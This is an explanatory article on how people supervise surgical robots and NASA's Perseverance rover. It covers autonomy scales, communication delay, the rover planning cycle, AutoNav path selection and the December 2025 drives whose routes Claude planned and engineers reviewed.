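# Why surgical robots and Mars rovers are still closely supervised by people

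## What does it mean to supervise a robot?

A surgical robot holds and moves instruments during an operation. A Mars rover drives across Mars, photographs the ground and examines rocks. Both are among the most capable robots in use, and people supervise both closely. A surgeon controls the surgical robot's instruments or watches them move. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Southern California, engineers write and check each plan before it goes to the rover.

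Surgical robots and Mars rovers can both do a good deal alone. NASA's Perseverance rover has driven more than 90% of its total distance with its onboard system evaluating the terrain, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) describes a laboratory robot that performed a lengthy phase of the procedure without human help, though on organs outside a living body. Yet engineers still review every set of rover commands, and Nordqvist wrote in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (September 2026) that surgeons control the operation in today's hospitals.

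Supervising a robot can mean several different jobs, and telling them apart helps explain why surgical robots and Mars rovers are still closely supervised. The time a signal takes to travel between person and machine rules some of these jobs out.

### The two machines

Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021 and has been studying and sampling ancient rocks since. By 11 October 2026 it had driven 45.22 km, farther than any other vehicle on another world. That was its 2,006th sol, a sol being a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes, which missions number from landing. Engineers called rover planners write and check its driving and arm commands. They give it waypoints, which are map positions to reach one after another, and they can mark keep-out zones that it must not enter. Between waypoints the onboard driving system, AutoNav, maps the terrain and picks a path. (The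 90% figure is slightly broader than this, since it also takes in some driving along paths that people had fixed, as Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, explain.)

The da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical, is the most widely used surgical robot, according to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*. The surgeon makes every surgical gesture at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, and the system transmits those gestures to robotic arms that hold the instruments at the patient's side. It cannot act without the surgeon's input. Most people mean the da Vinci when they speak of robotic surgery, but a few other surgical robots cut bone or remove tissue automatically.

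### Three kinds of control and three human jobs

In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance, and the robot starts no movement on its own. The da Vinci surgical robot works this way. In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task by itself, while a person sets the goal and limits, reviews the result and can intervene. A fully autonomous robot needs no person to choose its task or check its work. Neither Perseverance nor any surgical robot in hospitals is close to full autonomy.

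"Autonomous" also differs from "automatic". In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues reserve "automatic" for behaviour that is completely predictable. An automatic system makes small adjustments to outside conditions, but it fails if they vary too much. An autonomous system can adapt to a large change by planning its task again. By this definition, AutoNav can fairly be called autonomous, since it works out a new path when a rock blocks the old one. A machine that mills bone to a finished plan looks closer to automatic. A person supervising an automatic system mainly has to judge whether the conditions still match the plan, but with an autonomous system they also have to judge whether any new plan is good.

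These definitions describe the machine's share of the work more fully than the human's. The term "supervised autonomy" in particular covers two human jobs that have little in common.

The most direct way to supervise a robot is to control each of its movements, as a surgeon does at a da Vinci console. The robot starts no movement on its own, so a surgeon who is unsure what to do next can hold still.

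A person can also supervise a robot by watching it work and stopping it if necessary. The TSolution One, an orthopaedic robot from Think Surgical, prepares bone automatically for knee and hip operations while the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool. The surgeon may not need to intervene for most of the procedure. Watching protects the patient only if the surgeon notices trouble and the stop command reaches the robot in time to prevent harm.

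The remaining job is to plan beforehand and review afterwards, as rover planners do. They study images and terrain data, then write and check the commands. The rover drives on its own, and the planners learn what happened when its data arrive. They have to anticipate trouble because they can't react to it during the drive. The rover therefore has to stop itself, using fault protection rules that halt an activity when a measurement passes a set limit. It then waits for people to intervene.

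One person may do more than one of these jobs in a day. A surgeon using a TSolution One reviews the operative plan, then watches the robot carry it out. Software can also do part of a job while people do the rest. In December 2025, a generative AI model chose the waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives, which rover planners normally do by hand. Engineers still tested the drive commands on a virtual replica of the rover before sending them, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

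### The surgical scale

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for surgical robots, from full human control to operating without a person. They borrowed the idea from the levels already defined for self-driving cars and offered theirs as one possible framework to start a discussion. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a more recent review, still uses these levels to organise the field.

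| Level | How surgeon and robot divide the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands. | da Vinci |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control; the robot guides or supports the movement. | Mako (Stryker), for joint replacement |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task; the robot performs it. | AquaBeam (Procept BioRobotics), which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
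| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot generates a strategy; the surgeon selects or approves it. | TSolution One |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision. | None in use |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed. | None |

The levels are defined more precisely than their names suggest. Some surgical robots scale motion, turning a large movement of the surgeon's hand into a small one at the instrument's tip. Yang and colleagues place these robots at Level 0 because the output still represents the movement the surgeon wanted. A robot reaches Level 1 when the surgeon still moves the tool throughout but the robot contributes something of its own, such as a virtual boundary, a software limit that stops or resists the tool at the edge of a region defined before the cut.

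Between Levels 1 and 2, the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. In Yang and colleagues' example of Level 2, the surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon monitors and intervenes as needed. At Level 3 the robot also works out how to do the task, and the surgeon chooses among its strategies or approves the one it has selected. For Level 4 they imagine a robotic version of a resident, a doctor in training who operates under a senior surgeon's supervision. They considered the Level 5 robot science fiction.

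In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted the scale and applied it to real products. They found 49 surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023 in the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the United States. Forty-two were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The three Level 3 robots have narrow jobs: milling bone, taking prostate biopsies and harvesting hair follicles for transplants.

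Lee and colleagues start their scale at Level 1, so their survey counts a da Vinci as Level 1, while Attanasio and colleagues put it at Level 0. Attanasio and colleagues wrote that most commercial platforms were at Level 0, and Lee and colleagues put 86% of cleared robots at Level 1. Much of that difference comes from where the numbering begins, though it could be mistaken for the industry moving up a level.

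The scale also does not determine how closely a person needs to watch. Yang and colleagues describe a Level 3 surgical robot as able to perform a task without close oversight. Lee and colleagues classify the TSolution One as Level 3, yet its surgeon watches the cutting tool while it works. Although Yang and colleagues wrote for medicine, Perseverance's drives between waypoints fit their Level 2 fairly well, since people start a specific task and the machine performs it. But in their Level 2 example, the surgeon also monitors the work and intervenes as needed, which nobody can do for a rover on Mars, whatever its level.

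### What delay rules out

Suppose an engineer on Earth tried to watch Perseverance drive, with a finger on a stop button. The rover photographs a hazard, the image travels to Earth, and the stop command travels back. If the engineer reacts instantly, the rover moves this far in the meantime:

distance = speed × 2 × one-way signal delay

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance had covered 31,857 m in its standard autonomous mode in 343.76 hours, an effective rate of about 93 m an hour, or roughly 1.5 m a minute. A signal takes 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, according to NASA's *Space Communications*. The round trip therefore takes 8 to 48 minutes, and the rover covers about 12 to 74 m before the command arrives.

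The delay figures are loosely rounded. The same page puts Mars between about 35 million and 250 million miles away, distances that light covers in about 3 and 22 minutes. NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language*, by an engineer on the rover team, gives the same range, and *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, also calculates a maximum of about 22 minutes. A better estimate of how far the rover would drive before instructions from Earth reached it is therefore about 9 to 68 m. The correction makes no practical difference, because the rover would still reach or pass a rock that first appeared in the images a few metres ahead before the instructions arrived.

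A slower rover would overshoot less, but to limit the overshoot to one metre at the longest delay, it would have to drive at about 1.4 m an hour. A 100 m drive, which takes a little over an hour at the effective rate, would then take about three days of non-stop driving.

A stop command can take even longer to reach the rover, because the team and the rover are not always in contact. To command the rover, the team needs reserved time on one of the giant antennas of the Deep Space Network, NASA's system for talking to distant spacecraft. That antenna has to point at Mars while Perseverance is awake and has its own antenna turned towards Earth. A stop command that missed this window would have to wait for the next one. About every 26 months, the Sun also comes between the two planets and disrupts communication. McBrayer and colleagues estimate that the disruption lasts two to three weeks. Operators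 of robotic missions plan for this by pausing activities until contact is reliable again.

On Mars, then, people can't do the first two jobs, so they can only plan beforehand and review afterwards. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) attributes the development of autonomy on Mars rovers to the communication delay. Perseverance steers itself around rocks because no person could do it in time, not because engineers have concluded that it no longer needs them.

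The same formula gives a much milder result in surgery. If an instrument tip moves at 50 mm a second and the remote link has a round trip of 200 milliseconds (both figures are illustrative assumptions), the tip travels 10 mm before a correction reaches it, plus whatever it covers while the surgeon reacts. Ten millimetres could easily carry a blade beyond the tissue the surgeon meant to cut. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery*, which describes trials on large animals at the University of California San Diego, calls lag a continuing challenge for any remote-controlled surgery. But slowing down helps here. At 5 mm a second, that 10 mm falls to 1 mm, and the surgeon can keep working.

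When the console is in the same room as the robot, the signal delay is even shorter. The surgeon can control every movement, watch the machine move by itself, or approve its plan in advance, and hospitals already use all three arrangements. Delay explains why nobody drives Perseverance with a joystick, but not why surgeons still control every movement of most surgical robots.

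## How do people on Earth supervise a Mars rover?

People supervise Perseverance before and after it moves, working in shifts to turn the latest data from Mars into a plan. By March 2025, the team took less than six hours on average to plan one sol (a Martian day), according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a talk by JPL engineers who worked on the planning system. On Fridays, the team can plan three sols at once, and the rover works through all three on one set of instructions.

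According to Maimone and colleagues, the Robotic Operations team, which includes the rover planners and has had up to 60 engineers, is responsible for driving, the arm and drilling. Other teams handle the science instruments, power, heat and communications, and all the teams' commands have to fit into the same day.

### One planning cycle

The cycle starts when the rover's data reach Earth. One group of engineers examines how the wheels and steering performed, and another examines the arm. Image specialists build a three-dimensional mesh of the terrain and mark the rover's position on a map. The team also copies the rover's current state into a simulator as the starting point for the later rehearsal.

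Engineers can stop a rover from driving if they find a fault they don't understand. In February 2024, the brake on one of Perseverance's steering motors closed while the motor was still turning too fast. The mission allows each motor five such events in its lifetime, and this was that motor's third within 156 sols. Verma and colleagues report that the team halted driving to look for the cause. The rover moved again 14 sols later, after engineers changed the motor-control settings.

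If the rover is fit to move, scientists choose what it should study and where it should go next. They can also abandon a target. At Midtoya, they wanted to reach some bedrock, but the rover's wheels had so little grip on the sandy slope that the science team chose to move on.

Rover planners then work out the drive to the destination by setting waypoints, marking zones that limit the rover's path and deciding how much freedom it will have. They also write any arm commands, while other teams prepare observations and radio sessions.

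The team combines all this into one schedule. For more than two years after landing, people fixed the time of each activity in advance. Since October 2023, the rover's On Board Planner software has adjusted the times itself (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). But people still decide which activities go into the plan and what limits apply to them.

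Engineers then rehearse the commands in a simulator built from the rover's flight software. They also check them against the flight rules, the mission's standing restrictions on commands. Around the time of landing there were about 800 of these rules, and software could check only about 60. People checked most of the rest by hand. A team that wants an exception has to request a waiver.

The rehearsal doesn't cover everything that could happen. The rover can now start activities early, late or in a different order, so one plan can play out in many ways. The engineers originally intended to simulate all of these possibilities and prevent the bad ones, but they settled on simulating the most likely version of the day and reacting to real problems. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough, because the plan's own limits leave few surprises. Some activities must wait for others,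 and many can run only within a set window of time. No plan lets the rover choose between two different days' work, so the team won't plan a drive and later find that the rover drilled instead. The argument seems sound as long as people have set those limits correctly, so the limits are among the most important things to review.

The last step on the ground is labelled "Approve & Send" in the talk. Hazelrig and colleagues don't name the person who approves, and Maimone and colleagues, who describe the team's roles in some detail, don't mention a formal veto over the whole plan. In practice, several people can hold a plan back. Engineers can keep an unhealthy rover parked, scientists can drop a target, rover planners can reject a route, and a command that needs a waiver is left out if the waiver is refused. Project management also gave Robotic Operations some independence and a voice at the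 highest levels of the project, because its work depends on terrain that keeps changing.

People on Earth send the plan to the rover through the Deep Space Network, and the rover carries it out with nobody watching. If fault protection stops an activity, people deal with it in a later shift.

The team learns how a drive went when the next data arrive. A drive that stopped early isn't necessarily a failure. Verma and colleagues call any interruption of a driving command a "fault," but they expect every AutoNav drive to end with one, because the rover keeps driving until its allotted time runs out. They also treat most stops for lack of a safe path as normal, because the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about. To see why the software chose one path over another, planners can replay the drive in a program called Caspian, which shows the paths the software evaluated. JPL's *Visualizing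 Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* is one of these replays.

### Waypoints and zones

Planners study the ground using images from orbit and from the rover. The HiRISE camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter photographs it from above, and elevation models give the slopes. Together they show boulder fields, bedrock and sand ripples far beyond the rover's view. But even in the sharpest HiRISE images, a 25 cm rock fills only one pixel. The rover's own cameras show much finer detail, but only nearby, and boulders and rises block their view.

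Neither view directly shows how firm the ground is or what lies beneath it, so planners have to infer both. On one steep, sandy hill, they looked for a better route on the northern side because rocks were poking through there and the surface seemed likely to be less slippery. Elsewhere, two rocks, which Verma and colleagues compare to icebergs, jammed the rover's steering because they were mostly buried.

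Waypoints are usually no more than about 100 m apart, which NASA JPL says is to avoid hazards. That is close to the farthest people can check for hazards themselves. Up to December 2025, the farthest Perseverance had driven in one sol without using its own hazard map was 93 m. In the spring of 2024, it entered terrain too complex for AutoNav's settings at the time, and for two months planners sent it only as far as they could see was safe. Those 35 drives averaged 43 m, compared with 130 m for the mission's AutoNav drives.

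The 100 m applies to each leg, so a drive can be much longer. In June 2025 Perseverance covered nearly 412 m in one sol. Waypoints still matter on such a drive because AutoNav sees the terrain only from the rover's position and can't plan very far ahead, as Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* points out. Without them, it could follow clear ground into a dead end that was obvious from orbit. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, traces some of the caution to NASA's Spirit rover, which got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never got out.

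Planners use zones to limit how the rover travels between waypoints. AutoNav's map describes the shape of the ground, so keep-out zones are useful where planners suspect a danger that the map wouldn't show. Planners can also set keep-in zones, and the self-driving software must then pick routes inside them, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*.

Planners also choose a driving mode. In the standard autonomous mode, which accounted for 75% of the distance driven up to December 2025, the rover steers around keep-out zones and any obstacles it detects. Another 23% was unguarded driving, in which the rover follows the path sent from Earth and ignores any hazard map it has made itself. Planners very rarely use a guarded mode, in which the rover checks the ground ahead but stops at an obstacle instead of steering around it. They had never used a fourth mode, in which the rover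 would avoid keep-out zones without assessing the terrain.

### Why arm and drill work gets closer checks

A rover can drive past a rock with plenty of room to spare, but its arm may have to stop within a millimetre of the right place. The arm on the Perseverance rover carries SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds and minerals. SHERLOC's focus mechanism failed in January 2024, so the arm now has to focus the instrument by holding it within about half a millimetre of the right distance from the surface.

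In February 2025 the SHERLOC team wanted to examine the powder around a freshly drilled hole. This powder usually forms a steep cone, but the instrument needs a flat surface. Four sols after drilling, the rover pressed the plate of a contact sensor onto the powder twice to flatten it. The team then had the rover photograph the plate, to check for powder stuck to it, and take a close picture of the flattened patch.

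That close picture left the arm's sideways position uncertain by only 5.4 mm. With the rover's general engineering cameras, the uncertainty would have been 27.8 mm, about the width of the hole. Engineers ruled out any target within 12.7 mm of the hole's edge, and the scientists picked a spot outside that ring. Just before the arm moved in, the rover measured the distance to the surface again. The instrument took its measurement six sols after the drilling, and people inspected images and chose the next step along the way. On an ordinary AutoNav drive, the rover would have covered more than 100 m without any such check.

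Drilling also requires operators to predict how a rock will behave under pressure. Two stabilisers brace the drill against the rock. If they slip, the arm loses its grip and fault protection halts the work. Recovery is complicated and often takes one or more sols, so operators examine each target for pebbles, loose soil and uneven surfaces.

Rover operators don't always follow their own guidelines. In March 2025 they noted that a target named Great Mountain was more uneven than the guidelines for placing the drill allowed. The team accepted the risk because the scientists were very interested in the rock. The stabilisers slipped early on, and the rover failed to grind the patch the scientists wanted to study.

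In July 2025 the science team asked to try the drill on a small rock named Drakes Point, although the rock seemed likely to turn. The operators discussed whether this could damage the rover and decided that the worst likely result was a fault. The rock did move, and the arm stopped, but by then the drill had gone deep enough to expose a usable patch. The reviewers had accepted the risk of wasting a sol, but they would presumably have refused if they had expected damage to the rover. These accounts contain no clearer example of a veto.

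### How Curiosity differs

NASA's older Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012, also follows plans made by people on Earth, but it drives itself less. Loupia (2026) reports in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that Curiosity has driven itself for 6.2% of its distance, compared with about 90% for Perseverance. That would be about 2.4 km of the 38.07 km that NASA JPL gives for Curiosity in October 2026. The 6.2% figure comes from a French technology site, not NASA, but even a sizeable error would leave a wide gap between the rovers. Maimone and colleagues attribute Perseverance's higher share partly to better computing, including a second processor that helps it analyse images as it drives.

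Curiosity's daily schedule also depends more on people. JPL considered an onboard scheduler while designing the mission but didn't adopt one. When Curiosity landed, two teams worked for a total of 16 hours on each planning cycle. By 2020 a single team could finish a cycle in seven hours. Perseverance's planners have cut the time further, even though they plan for a more independent rover.

### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

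On 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL tried giving part of the rover planners' job to Claude, a vision-language model (an AI model that can interpret both images and text) made by Anthropic. JPL supplied HiRISE images and slope data from elevation models. Claude used these to identify features such as boulder fields, outcrops and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers first gave Claude information they had gathered over years of driving the rover. The model then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL developed for earlier Mars rovers. NASA marks seven waypoints on the 246 m second drive, roughly one every 35 m, so most of the ten-metre segments presumably didn't end at a waypoint.

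According to Anthropic, Claude planned the route without seeing the pictures taken from the ground, which human planners use together with the orbital images. If that is correct, NASA JPL's statement that Claude used the same images and data that human planners rely on isn't quite right. The ground pictures gave a clearer view of the sand ripples where the route ran through a narrow corridor between them, so the rover planners divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic describes the changes overall as minor.

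NASA's map of the route shows that human planners also laid out the short opening stretch of the second drive, using the rover's own pictures of the ground ahead. NASA JPL therefore overstated the AI's role when it announced that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners."

Engineers ran the commands on the rover's virtual replica and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are values the rover would report about itself during the drive. NASA JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation was also used to predict the rover's position and any hazards, and that the mission uses it every day. By that account, JPL didn't have to create a new check for Claude's commands.

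A simulation can only test commands against the terrain in its data, so the number of variables checked is little evidence of how well anyone knew the ground. If a sand ripple is missing from the data, checking more variables won't reveal it. People with better pictures spotted the problem in the corridor.

Perseverance drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m in two and a half hours on the second. Both drives were longer than the 130 m average for earlier AutoNav drives, but well short of the record. AutoNav still chose the exact path within the keep-in zones as the rover drove. On the second drive the actual track matched the planned one very closely, so AutoNav seems to have made only small adjustments to Claude's route.

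The work was divided as follows:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Finding hazards in orbital images and slope data | Claude |
| Drawing the path and setting waypoints | Claude, except for the opening stretch of the second drive |
| Writing the drive commands | Claude, according to Anthropic |
| Comparing the route with ground images and changing it | Rover planners |
| Testing the commands in simulation | JPL engineers |
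| Steering between waypoints | AutoNav |
| Studying the rover's choices afterwards | Rover planners |

Claude did a skilled and time-consuming part of the planning, while people still decided whether the result was safe to send. The two drives show that a model can produce a usable route from orbital data, but not that it plans as well as a person, since the rover's track may have matched the plan closely because the ground was easy. A better test would have Claude and human planners plan routes over the same terrain, then count the corrections that reviewers made to each route.

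Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time. Route planning is only one part of a shift, so halving it would shorten the whole cycle by much less than half. The saving would shrink further if reviewers needed longer to check routes from an unfamiliar model than routes from a colleague.

There is little sign that the method had become routine by October 2026. When NASA JPL announced Perseverance's distance record that month, it still described the rover as driving between waypoints that rover planners on Earth had selected. In January, Vandi Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, had described AI tools that would help rovers handle drives of a kilometre or more with less work for their operators. In October, Verma wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026) that the team was still exploring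 how generative AI could guide AutoNav along a longer planned route.

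## What does the rover decide for itself?

Once a plan reaches Mars, Perseverance picks its own path between waypoints and its own start times for many of the day's activities. In February 2026 it also began to find its own position on an orbital map, which people on Earth had done until then. People still choose the destinations, the activities and the limits.

### How AutoNav picks a path

AutoNav starts with pairs of pictures. The rover's navigation cameras sit side by side, so a rock appears in a slightly different place in the left image than in the right. The nearer the rock, the larger the shift, and the software can work out the distance from it:

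distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

A distant rock barely shifts between the two stereo pictures, so a small error in measuring the shift causes a large error in the calculated distance. Distances measured from stereo pictures are therefore most accurate close to the rover.

NASA JPL reports that Perseverance processes 600,000 measurement points each time it looks at the terrain. Sojourner, the small rover NASA landed in 1997, used 20. AutoNav turns the points into a height map, which records how high each patch of ground is. The path-planning software ENav looks up to 15 m ahead for hazards, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, which reports on a paper about ENav by Toupet and colleagues.

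According to a poster from NASA JPL, ENav chooses a path across this map from a fixed tree of arcs and turns, which branches into hundreds of candidate paths. The software does a basic ranking of these paths, using factors that include how long the rover would take to drive and steer along each one and how far from the goal it would end up, so a path that heads towards the waypoint will usually rank above a long detour.

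A highly ranked path may still be unsafe, so ENav checks it with a slower calculation called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). Clearance is the gap between the rover's underside and the ground. It depends on more than the height of a rock, because a rock that would pass safely under the body on level ground could scrape it if a wheel had dropped into a hollow. ENav runs ACE on the highest-ranked paths first and, if they all fail, continues down the list until one passes.

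Ranking the paths before checking their clearance saves a lot of computing. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that there are 500 paths, that ranking one takes one unit of time, and that checking its clearance takes 50. Checking every path would take 25,000 units. If ENav ranks them all and the third on the list is the first to pass, the total is 500 + 3 × 50 = 650 units. If the first 199 fail and the next one passes, the total is 10,500.

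So ENav saves least among dense rocks, where ACE rejects many of the direct paths. On very difficult ground, it can run out of time before it finds a safe path. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* proposes two heuristics, or computational shortcuts, that would rank the paths better, so ACE would have fewer bad ones to reject. One heuristic uses machine learning, but ACE would still check any path before the rover took it.

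The fixed tree also limits which routes ENav can find. If the only gap between two boulders needs a turn that isn't among the candidates, ENav won't find that route from where the rover stands, though it might from a metre or two further on. The rover may therefore stop for lack of a safe path even when the ground is passable.

Perseverance does all this while moving, which its engineers call "thinking while driving". In 2021 NASA said this and other improvements might let the rover reach 120 m an hour. Curiosity, which had an earlier version of AutoNav and was climbing a mountain, covered about 20 m an hour. In 2023 Perseverance crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide. According to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, the crossing took about a third of the time that other NASA Mars rovers would have needed. Planners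 had mapped the general route, and AutoNav found the way between the boulders.

AutoNav works better at some times of day than at others, so people have to plan drives around its limits. Maimone and colleagues explain that for the record drive of 412 m in June 2025, the team scheduled the rover to start as soon as its motors were warm. They used the tilt of the ground to work out how late it could continue before the Sun shone into its cameras. They also timed the rover's check of its orientation against the Sun partway through the drive, because if it had tried too soon after noon, it would have had to wait for the Sun to sink lower.

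Glare still limits when the rover can drive. Mark Maimone, the deputy team chief for robotic operations, told NASA JPL in October 2026 that glare is why the rover parks by mid-afternoon when it is driving towards the Sun.

### How the rover measures its own movement

Perseverance uses visual odometry to measure how far it has moved, because its wheels can spin on loose sand, which makes counting their turns unreliable. The software picks out distinctive features, such as the edges of stones, in one pair of stereo images and finds them again in the next. Stereo vision gives the distance to each feature. If they are all half a metre closer, the rover has moved half a metre forward. Tracking many features at once also shows whether it has slid sideways or turned.

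The rover then compares the measured movement with the movement its wheels should have produced:

slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance commanded)

If the wheels turn far enough to carry the rover 10 m but visual odometry measures only 7 m, the slip is 30%. Maimone and colleagues report slip above 94% at Midtoya, the sandy slope that the science team gave up on. At that rate, 10 m of wheel travel moves the rover less than 60 cm.

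The measurement corrects the rover's estimate of its position, so the rover doesn't count a waypoint as reached when it is still several metres short. It also lets fault protection end a drive when slip passes a limit people have set. On Summerland Trail, a steep and unexpectedly loose climb, the team let AutoNav keep driving with slip limits above 50%.

Perseverance has used visual odometry for over 99% of its driving, including drives in which people set the path. The method needs ground with enough visible detail to track, which parts of Mars lack.

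### What "90% autonomous" means

Rover planners choose a driving mode for each part of a drive. Maimone and colleagues give these totals up to sol 1710, in December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of all driving | Effective speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid-all | Steers around keep-out zones and hazards that it detects | 31,857 m | 75.28% | 93 m/h |
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.42% | 82 m/h |
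| Guarded | Assesses the terrain and stops if an obstacle is in the path | 257 m | 0.61% | 91 m/h |
| Keep-out zones only | Avoids the marked zones but not other hazards | 0 m | 0% | – |

The shares add up to 99.31%, which leaves about 290 m of driving outside the four modes.

Avoid-all and guarded driving add up to about 76%, well short of the 90% in the same paper, which also includes some driving along fixed paths. The paper's charts show another category, "mapping", in which the rover analyses the terrain as it drives. The table has no row for mapping, but it defines unguarded driving as following the path from Earth regardless of what image processing is running on board, so its unguarded total appears to include mapping drives.

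The totals support that reading. The rover had commanded about 42.3 km of driving, and onboard terrain analysis ran for 90% of that, or roughly 38.1 km. Avoid-all and guarded driving account for 32.1 km, so the analysis must also have run for at least 6 km of the unguarded driving, about three-fifths of it. On those stretches the rover made a hazard map but didn't use it to steer.

NASA's public wording has become more exact. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* quotes a December 2025 NASA statement that more than 90% of the journey "has relied on autonomous driving". In October 2026, NASA JPL wrote that the rover had driven more than 90% of its distance using AutoNav "to evaluate the terrain". The later wording is accurate for all the drives it covers, while the earlier wording could easily make a reader think that the rover had steered itself for 90% of the way.

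The 75% figure is the better measure of how much the rover decides, but it is an upper limit. In avoid-all mode the rover can leave the direct path, but on open ground it may have no reason to. A drive across a flat plain counts towards the 75% just as much as one through a boulder field. To measure how much AutoNav's choices matter, engineers would have to compare the rover's tracks with the paths it would have followed without the hazard map.

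The table shows that avoid-all driving was about 12% faster than unguarded driving, even though the rover had to pick its own path. This is probably partly because planners have used directed driving for awkward work, such as crossing loose slopes sideways or backwards, where the rover would be slow under any software. Still, the figures suggest that letting the rover choose its path adds little time.

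Older rovers chose their own paths for much less of their driving. NASA JPL puts the share at about 5% for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, and 6.2% for Curiosity. Robotics Center's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026) also gives the 6.2% figure. It's unclear whether these figures count driving in the same way as Perseverance's 90%. But even under a narrower definition, Perseverance's share is 75%, which is 12 times Curiosity's.

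Better software explains only part of that gap. Early in Curiosity's mission, small, sharp rocks began to punch holes in its wheels. Jennifer Trosper, a project manager for Perseverance, told The Robot Report that Curiosity couldn't use its AutoNav because of the wheel wear, since the software didn't avoid such rocks. Perseverance has sturdier wheels, with 48 treads instead of 24, and more room under its body. Its engineers could let AutoNav do more of the driving partly because running over a small rock by mistake would do less damage.

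### How the rover finds itself on a map

Visual odometry measures each short movement well, but it has no fixed landmark to measure from, so small errors add up with every step. An error in direction is especially serious because the position error it causes grows with distance. If its heading were wrong by one degree, the rover would be about 1.7 m off to the side after 100 m and about 7 m after 400 m.

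Errors in a rover's position estimate affect safety because people draw keep-out zones on a map. The larger the possible error, the further the rover has to stay from each zone to be certain to remain outside it. If planners leave a 20 m corridor between two zones and the estimate could be off by up to 5 m, only the middle 10 m is certainly safe. If it could be off by up to 10 m, no safe corridor remains.

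People used to correct the rover's estimate of its position by matching its pictures with orbital images and sending it the result. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* notes that this takes a complete communication cycle between Earth and Mars, which limits how far the rover can go without help. In *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars*, Vandi Verma compares the rover to someone alone in a desert who can make one phone call a day to ask where they are.

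Mars has no GPS satellites, so a new method called global localization finds the rover's position by comparing its pictures with an orbital map that the team has already sent it. The rover stops and takes five stereo pairs of pictures. Software converts them into a view from directly overhead, then looks for the matching place on the map. The map the team sent in December 2025 had a resolution of 50 cm per pixel and covered part of Lac de Charmes, the region the rover was about to explore.

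The rover's main processors would need hours for this work. Maimone and colleagues describe how engineers moved it to a commercial Snapdragon processor, already on the rover as part of the base station for the Ingenuity helicopter. The Snapdragon is more than 20 times faster and finishes in minutes, but its memory has no radiation protection or built-in error correction and has started to fail.

The first sign of a problem was that the program gave slightly different positions, less than a millimetre apart, when engineers ran it several times on identical data. A memory test then found at least 46 weak bits, or about one in 370 million. These are memory cells that can't reliably hold a 1 and flip to 0 within seconds. The errors became more frequent at higher temperatures. A difference of a millimetre wouldn't endanger a rover, but nobody could rule out a more serious error from another flipped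 bit.

In response, the engineers wrote software that stops the program from using the parts of memory with known weak bits. In November 2025, repeated runs on two sols showed no corruption. The engineers also had the rover run the whole calculation more than once and compare the answers. Their original design required an exact match. Because new weak bits might turn up during a run, they relaxed this requirement, and the rover now accepts answers whose positions and uncertainty agree within set limits, nominally 10 cm.

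The first full test took place on sol 1762 (2 February 2026), after an autonomous drive of 159 m. The first attempt failed early because of a memory error. The next two finished with identical results, so the rover accepted them and updated its own position. On sol 1775 (16 February), it needed only two runs, which again gave identical results. Maimone and colleagues call this the first time that a NASA Mars rover has used a processor without radiation hardening in an onboard safety assessment.

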